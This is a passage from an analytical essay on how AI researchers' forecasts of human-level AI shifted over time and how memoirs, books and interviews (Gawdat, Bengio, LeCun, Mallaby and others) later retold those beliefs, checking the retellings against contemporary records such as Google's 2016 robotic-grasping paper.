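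The regional mix of a sample could change the average forecast even if no researcher changed their mind. If 30% of a sample came from Asia and 70% from North America, the simple average wait would be about 61 years. With equal numbers from each, it would be 52 years.

The 2016 and 2019 surveys allow the fairest comparison for the 2010s because both drew on authors at the same conferences, and they show no sign that human-level AI had come to seem closer. Hinton's 2015 estimate of "no sooner than 2070" was therefore not unusually late, while Legg's 50% date of 2028 was 12 years earlier than even the AGI group's. Still, the 2016 respondents together gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2025, so at least some took an early arrival seriously.

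The large shift came after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The 50% date for all tasks was 2060 in the summer 2022 survey and 2047 a year later. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the latest repeat, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, gave 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all jobs. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented even then, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey samples from.

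## 2020 to 2026: how the story was retold

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner, and journalists began asking them what they had believed ten or fifteen years earlier. Most books and interviews about the beliefs of the 2000s and 2010s therefore come from people who already knew how well large language models worked.

*Genius Makers* (2021), by the *New York Times* reporter Cade Metz, is the main exception. Metz interviewed more than 400 people over eight years, so some of his material dates from about 2013 and is nearly as good as a record made at the time. *Times Higher Education* introduced Gilbey's (2021) review of the book by saying that it described "attempts to reach the holy grail of technological innovation", though nobody knew in 2021 whether those attempts would succeed.

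### Five books and their witnesses

Four later books cover much of the same ground: Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024), Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025) and Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026).

| Book | Main subject | Witnesses | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metz, 2021 | Geoffrey Hinton and the spread of deep learning through the big companies | More than 400 people | A news reporter's |
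| Olson, 2024 | Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis as rivals | People from both companies, and published reports | Critical of Microsoft's and Google's influence |
| Hao, 2025 | OpenAI and the costs of the AI industry | About 260 people, more than 90 of them from OpenAI | Strongly critical |
| Hagey, 2025 | Altman's life | More than 250 interviews, some with Altman and his family | A biographer's |
| Mallaby, 2026 | Hassabis and DeepMind | More than 30 hours with Hassabis, plus his rivals, mentors and partners | Largely admiring |

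Long access to a subject helps an author notice contradictions, but it also gives the subject many chances to shape the story. The Council on Foreign Relations, the think tank where Mallaby works, announced his book in *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, which quotes his judgement that Hassabis's goal "is scientific enlightenment, not money or power". The main source for this judgement is Hassabis himself, though Mallaby also talked to an estranged co-founder, presumably Mustafa Suleyman, who had reason to contradict him.

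OpenAI did not cooperate with Hao, so she relied on documents and on current and former employees, some of whom had left after quarrels.

Mallaby tells the story of OpenAI's founding from Hassabis's point of view, and may therefore be wrong about where the idea came from. According to a passage quoted in the LessWrong *Book review*, Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, then used what they had heard "to double-cross" Hassabis. But Altman and Musk agreed on their plan for a rival laboratory in June 2015. If the board met later that summer, Musk did not get the idea there, although Hassabis could still reasonably have felt betrayed.

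Authors can also miss people whom their witnesses don't mention. A different *Book review*, in the engineering magazine *IEEE Micro*, places Mallaby's book "at the boundary between history and journalism". It points out that the US National Science Foundation gave Fei-Fei Li half a million dollars in 2009, when nobody else would fund ImageNet, the image collection behind the 2012 breakthrough. Mallaby credits Li but leaves out the grant. The review itself gets the book's title wrong, calling it *The Infinite Machine*, and dates Google's purchase of DeepMind to 2013 instead of 2014.

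The books aren't always independent sources. Metz, Hao and Hagey all describe a dinner at the Rosewood hotel near Stanford in the summer of 2015, where Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and a few others discussed starting a laboratory. Only about ten people were there, and Brockman had written about the evening on his blog by 2017. Anyone who later described it to an author could have read his version first.

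Suppose a witness gets a detail wrong one time in ten. The chance that five authors all get it wrong is 1 in 100,000 if they rely on five independent witnesses, but 1 in 10 if they all rely on the same one. Readers usually can't tell whether authors shared a witness, because many former employees spoke on condition of anonymity. Outsiders can't count how many of Hao's 90 sources at OpenAI also talked to Hagey.

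The problem is worse for DeepMind's first years. The evidence for what its three founders privately expected in 2010 comes mainly from their own accounts, so five books could agree about those expectations and still rely on the memories of the same two or three people.

### Gawdat and the robot arms

Mo Gawdat was chief business officer of Google X, the laboratory where Google Brain began. He had been a programmer, but at Google he was an executive, not a researcher. His 2021 book *Scary Smart* warns that machines will soon be far more intelligent than people. In the introduction to the German edition, Gawdat (2022) calls his view of AI's development unique and the facts behind his claims irrefutable.

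He traces his change of mind to a group of robot arms that were learning to pick things up. He has told the story several times:

| Telling | Before the first success | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, to the journalist Hugo Rifkind | "Week after week of fumbling", in Rifkind's words | All the arms could pick up the yellow ball the next day, and anything at all two days after that |
| About 2022, to the property finance company Walker & Dunlop | "A few weeks into the experiment" | All the arms suddenly learned to grip the ball, and very quickly every toy |
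| 2023, in Diary of CEO's *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!* | He often walked past and thought it would never work | One arm picked up the ball on a Friday, and every arm could do it on Monday |

The versions agree on the main points: the arms failed for a long time, one succeeded with a yellow ball, and within days they had all mastered the task. But every version comes from Gawdat, so their agreement shows only that his story has been fairly stable since 2021.

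Google's researchers published an experiment that resembles it. Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, used between 6 and 14 arms at a time and recorded about 800,000 attempts over two months. One of the four authors was Alex Krizhevsky, who had built the network that won the ImageNet contest. The system worked like this:

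1. A camera looked over the arm's shoulder into a bin of household and office objects.
2. A neural network received the picture and a possible movement of the gripper, and estimated the chance that the movement would end in a successful grasp.
3. The program compared many possible movements, chose the most promising and started to carry it out. It repeated this two to five times a second, so it could correct its mistakes.
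4. After closing the gripper, the arm checked whether the fingers had stayed more than a centimetre apart. It also photographed the bin before and after dropping whatever it held, because the first test often missed thin objects.
5. The researchers added the result to a shared collection and used it to train the next version of the network for all the arms.

Much of this fits Gawdat's description. There was a room full of robot arms, nobody programmed them with particular grasps, a camera helped to record successes, and each arm benefited from what the others had done. The comparison with children also dates from the time. Levine (2016) wrote in *Deep Learning for Robots*, posted on Google's research blog on 8 March that year, that a child can grasp objects reliably after one year, whereas networked robots can share their experience instantly.

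The weeks of failure don't fit the reported figures. Levine and colleagues report that arms moving at random succeeded on 10% to 30% of attempts, depending on the objects. Levine gives the total practice time as about 3,000 robot-hours, which comes to one attempt every 13 or 14 seconds. At a 10% success rate, an arm would on average pick something up within about two and a half minutes. Its chance of failing 100 times in a row, which would take less than 25 minutes, is about 1 in 38,000.

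The results don't show sudden mastery either. Levine and colleagues trained versions of the network on different shares of the data and tested them on new objects. Random grasping failed 72.5% of the time. The network failed 47.5% of the time with roughly the first eighth of the data, 36.7% with a quarter, 25% with half and 17.5% with all of it. It improved steadily over two months, and the final system still dropped or missed about one object in six. The researchers also doubted that it would work on shelves or in narrow spaces.

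Records made at the time conflict on how often the researchers updated the arms' network, so it is unclear whether all the arms could have improved over one weekend. Levine wrote in a blog post that the researchers trained the network each day and installed it on the robots the following day, which would make this easy. But according to the paper, which came out the same month with Levine as lead author, they updated it only four times during the whole experiment. In either case, a new network learned from everything the arms had done rather than from one lucky grasp.

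Gawdat may have seen different robot arms. A later version of *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* adds a second experiment, with 8 robots of another type and more than 900,000 grasp attempts. The laboratory, now called X, has mentioned having more than one robot training lab. Gawdat remembers children's toys, whereas the published experiment used household and office objects. He may also have walked past before collection of the published data began, while engineers were still getting the equipment to work. Nobody can now verify his details about the yellow ball, the Friday or what he felt.

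The checkable details in his other stories vary in accuracy. He told both Rifkind and Walker & Dunlop that Google's cat experiment took place in 2009, although the project behind it began in 2011. In *Scary Smart* he writes that AI should be a billion times more intelligent than people by 2049. Two years after the book came out, he told Diary of a CEO that the date in it was 2045.

In 2023 Gawdat also said that the yellow ball was "when I decided to leave". He did connect his departure with AI at the time. *Google exec ditches Moonshot labs for hippy life* (Davies, 2018) quotes him saying in a video that "artificial intelligence is real, it's here", and his organisation, #onebillionhappy, issued a press release titled *Mo Gawdat Left Google X to Guide the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. But the organisation's purpose was to make a billion people happier, in memory of his son, who had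 died in 2014. And if the arms he saw were the ones in the 2016 paper, he stayed at Google for about two more years after seeing them.

Mo Gawdat was probably impressed by a real experiment and later described two months of gradual progress as if it had happened in a weekend. His book *Scary Smart* is useful evidence that an executive at Google X had become worried about AI by 2018, but it is unreliable about how the robots learned.

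### Bengio's account of why he set the question aside

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, began to warn publicly about superhuman AI in 2023. That August, he explained in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* why he had not done so before. He had thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away" and that its benefits would come long before its dangers. He also thought such AI would probably work quite differently from existing systems, so nobody could yet design safety measures for it.

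In Obsolete's interview that autumn, *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, Bengio said he first came across the idea of existential risk from AI about a decade earlier. He had supervised a master's student, David Krueger, who was already very concerned about it. In 2019 he read Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* before it was published and understood the argument "intellectually", but it did not change his view that AI research was on a good course.

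His statements from the 2010s support most of this. In early 2015 he told *Popular Science* that he would be baffled if anyone could soon build a machine with the intelligence of a mouse. In 2018 he told Martin Ford, for the book *Architects of Intelligence*, that it was fine for some people to study existential risk but that he considered such scenarios "science fiction". He added that things might be different in a few decades.

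His later account is less complete on how actively he had rejected the idea. In 2023 he wrote that he had not paid enough attention to the possibility of losing control, and he told Obsolete that he, like many people, "didn't really want to look in places that were not comfortable". He had in fact discussed the subject with several interviewers and given reasons for his opinion, though these statements make it sound as if he had avoided it. He admits that he believed the usual arguments for dismissing the risk, but not that he had made some of them in public.

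He also leaves out that he once doubted whether machines as smart as people would go on to become superintelligent, as Miles Brundage reported in 2015. By August 2023 he thought human-level AI would automatically lead to superhuman AI, because computers calculate exactly and share what they learn much faster than people can. He describes only his old opinion about when AGI would come, though he had also changed his mind about what would follow it.

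It is harder to judge whether discomfort kept Bengio from thinking about the danger, because his stated reasons were enough to explain his view. Krueger's account of how Bengio reacted to his concerns at the time would be more useful than another interview with Bengio.

Bengio's retellings of his change of mind have become simpler. In the August 2023 post, he recalls that he first looked for ChatGPT's failures and found them, grew more impressed over a month or two, and became gradually more worried during the winter and spring. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he dates the "pivot" to ChatGPT, when he realised that things were moving faster than he and his colleagues had expected. The shorter account is accurate enough, but a listener could easily think he changed his mind in a single moment.

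The interviewer for Obsolete asked Bengio whether he had gone from expecting human-level AI in 20 to 100 years to expecting it in 5 to 20, and he answered, "Yeah, exactly." But in August he had written "decades to centuries", which allows for much later dates. On 31 May 2023 the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Less than three months later he denied having said so, and wrote that he had only called the situation emotionally challenging.

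His story is unflattering, since he calls himself "wrong and short-sighted", and this makes it easier to believe. But it has also helped him, because a scientist who built the technology and then rejected his own optimism is a persuasive witness. In November 2023 he took charge of the first "State of the Science" report on the most advanced AI.

### Memoirs by people who were not persuaded

LeCun and Hinton are Bengio's closest colleagues, but LeCun has not followed the other two. In his 2019 memoir, *Quand la machine apprend* ("When the machine learns"), and in many talks since, he has accepted that machines will eventually surpass people. But he thinks that this will need new methods and that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Bengio mentions many debates with his "friend Yann LeCun" in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*.

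LeCun had seen the same language models as Bengio and knew as much about how they worked, so ChatGPT can't fully explain why Bengio changed his mind and LeCun didn't. Something else must have mattered too, such as how much each man had expected from language models or how convincing he found the arguments about losing control of AI.

Kai-Fu Lee, who ran Google's business in China from 2005 to 2009, changed his views in the opposite direction from most of the people in these books. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), he quotes his doctoral application essay from the early 1980s, which described AI as a way to explain human thought. He writes that he later gave up this view, partly because he fell ill with cancer in 2013 and came to value love above work. He expected AGI to take many decades, if not centuries, because it would need several breakthroughs as large as deep learning.

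Both memoirs came out before ChatGPT, so their authors could not have adjusted their memories to fit its success. They also show that experience at a large AI company didn't lead everyone to expect superintelligence soon. But sceptics have interests too. LeCun left Meta, Facebook's parent company, at the end of 2025 to start a company that uses other methods and stands to gain if language models turn out to be a dead end.

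### Which old remarks people revive

In 2025 the journalist Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez revived Larry Page's October 2000 interview about search and artificial intelligence. It was a good choice because the interview was genuine and Google had since become one of the leading AI companies. Craig Silverstein's guess of 200 to 300 years is equally good evidence of what people at Google thought in those years, but journalists have much less reason to revive it.

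Suppose that in 2005 a hundred researchers each predicted that AGI would arrive in a different year from 2010 to 2109. If it arrived in that range, one of them would have been exactly right. Someone who interviewed only that researcher would hear a detailed explanation of how they had known, and might conclude that the signs had been clear in 2005. To find out whether the researcher had real insight, the interviewer would need to look at all hundred forecasts, or at the researcher's other forecasts.

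Failed forecasts are more easily forgotten. In 2023 Gawdat told *Diary of a CEO* that GPT-5 could be a few months away and that a tenfold improvement would give it an IQ of 1,600. OpenAI released GPT-5 more than two years later. IQ compares people with one another, so a score 100 standard deviations above the average has no clear meaning. Gawdat returned to the programme on 1 June 2026 for *Tech Whistleblower*. According to the episode description, he would explain why AGI had already arrived and why 30% of jobs would disappear by 2027. He had another book due that October.

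Critics also quote selectively. To present AGI as a religion, they can quote Sergey Brin on "the mind of God", Gawdat's "we're creating God", or Hassabis telling Mallaby that he wanted "to draw closer to what might be called God". All three quotations are real, but Brin was describing a perfect search engine and Hassabis was talking about understanding the universe. Neither man said in these remarks how likely he thought superintelligence was or when he expected it.

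AI's successes in 2026 make all of this worse. The *IEEE Micro* reviewer mentions the explosive growth of coding assistants as something Mallaby could not have foreseen. Each such success makes it easier for people to remember having expected further progress, and makes old scepticism look more foolish than it was. Bengio was talking about the near future when he made his remark about the mouse, which sounds absurd now. In early 2015, the best-known systems played Atari games and wrote captions for photographs.

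### AGI talk as hype

Some scholars think that asking what people sincerely believed misses the main point, because talk of AGI does a job for companies whether or not anyone believes it. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, develops this argument from statements by leading figures in the industry. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Ordinary hype promises quick results, so people find out fairly soon if the promise fails.
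2. AGI's promoters promise to transform civilisation at some vague point in the future. Since neither the date nor the definition is fixed, almost nobody can show that they are wrong. Belsunces Gonçalves calls this "deep hype".
3. Scenarios, prototypes and technical language make the imagined machine seem real, and the authority of science keeps people from treating it as fiction.
4. Investors and governments respond with money and attention, which help to keep the promise going.
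5. The companies can then present regulation as out of date and themselves as the right people to manage humanity's future.

Vaguely defined technologies survive disappointing results better than precisely defined ones. Belsunces Gonçalves contrasts them with insulin, whose narrow purpose makes a failure hard to explain away. A company that misses a date for AGI can change the date or the definition. In 2026, for example, Gawdat and some executives said AGI had arrived, while Shane Legg disagreed.

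The argument also fits some of OpenAI's private records, such as the 2018 email in which Brockman listed the prospect of AGI within ten years under fundraising.

But the argument better explains why talk of AGI spread after money arrived than why anyone believed in AGI before. The idea goes back at least to I. J. Good in the 1960s, although Belsunces Gonçalves writes that free-market enthusiasts and people focused on the far future have promoted AGI since its conception in the twenty-first century. Legg and Marcus Hutter had no product to sell when they worked out their measure of intelligence.

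Some of these people also risked their reputations, as Legg noted in 2009. He later claimed that Hinton and Bengio both thought his forecast "pretty crazy", but this is weaker evidence because a founder benefits from being seen as having stood alone. Bengio's own account does support the claim, though. He expected human-level AI to take decades to centuries, so he would have found a date in the 2020s far too early.

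Belief in AGI could also help raise money, as it did when DeepMind won over Peter Thiel. A founder can sincerely believe in AGI and still exaggerate how close it is. When Obsolete's interviewer asked Bengio why companies were trying to build AGI, Bengio first suggested that it could make them "super, super rich". He then said profit was not the whole explanation, because many of the people involved knew about the dangers and had signed a public statement about them. He thought they were betting that they could build machines that were both safe and very powerful.

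Conversations inside companies are better evidence of sincere interest in AGI than speeches to investors. In 2023 TIME reported that Legg had started a group at DeepMind for staff interested in AGI, with its own message channel and meetings. About 600 people had joined, which suggests that the interest was more than a sales pitch. They made up about a quarter of the staff at a company founded to build AGI.
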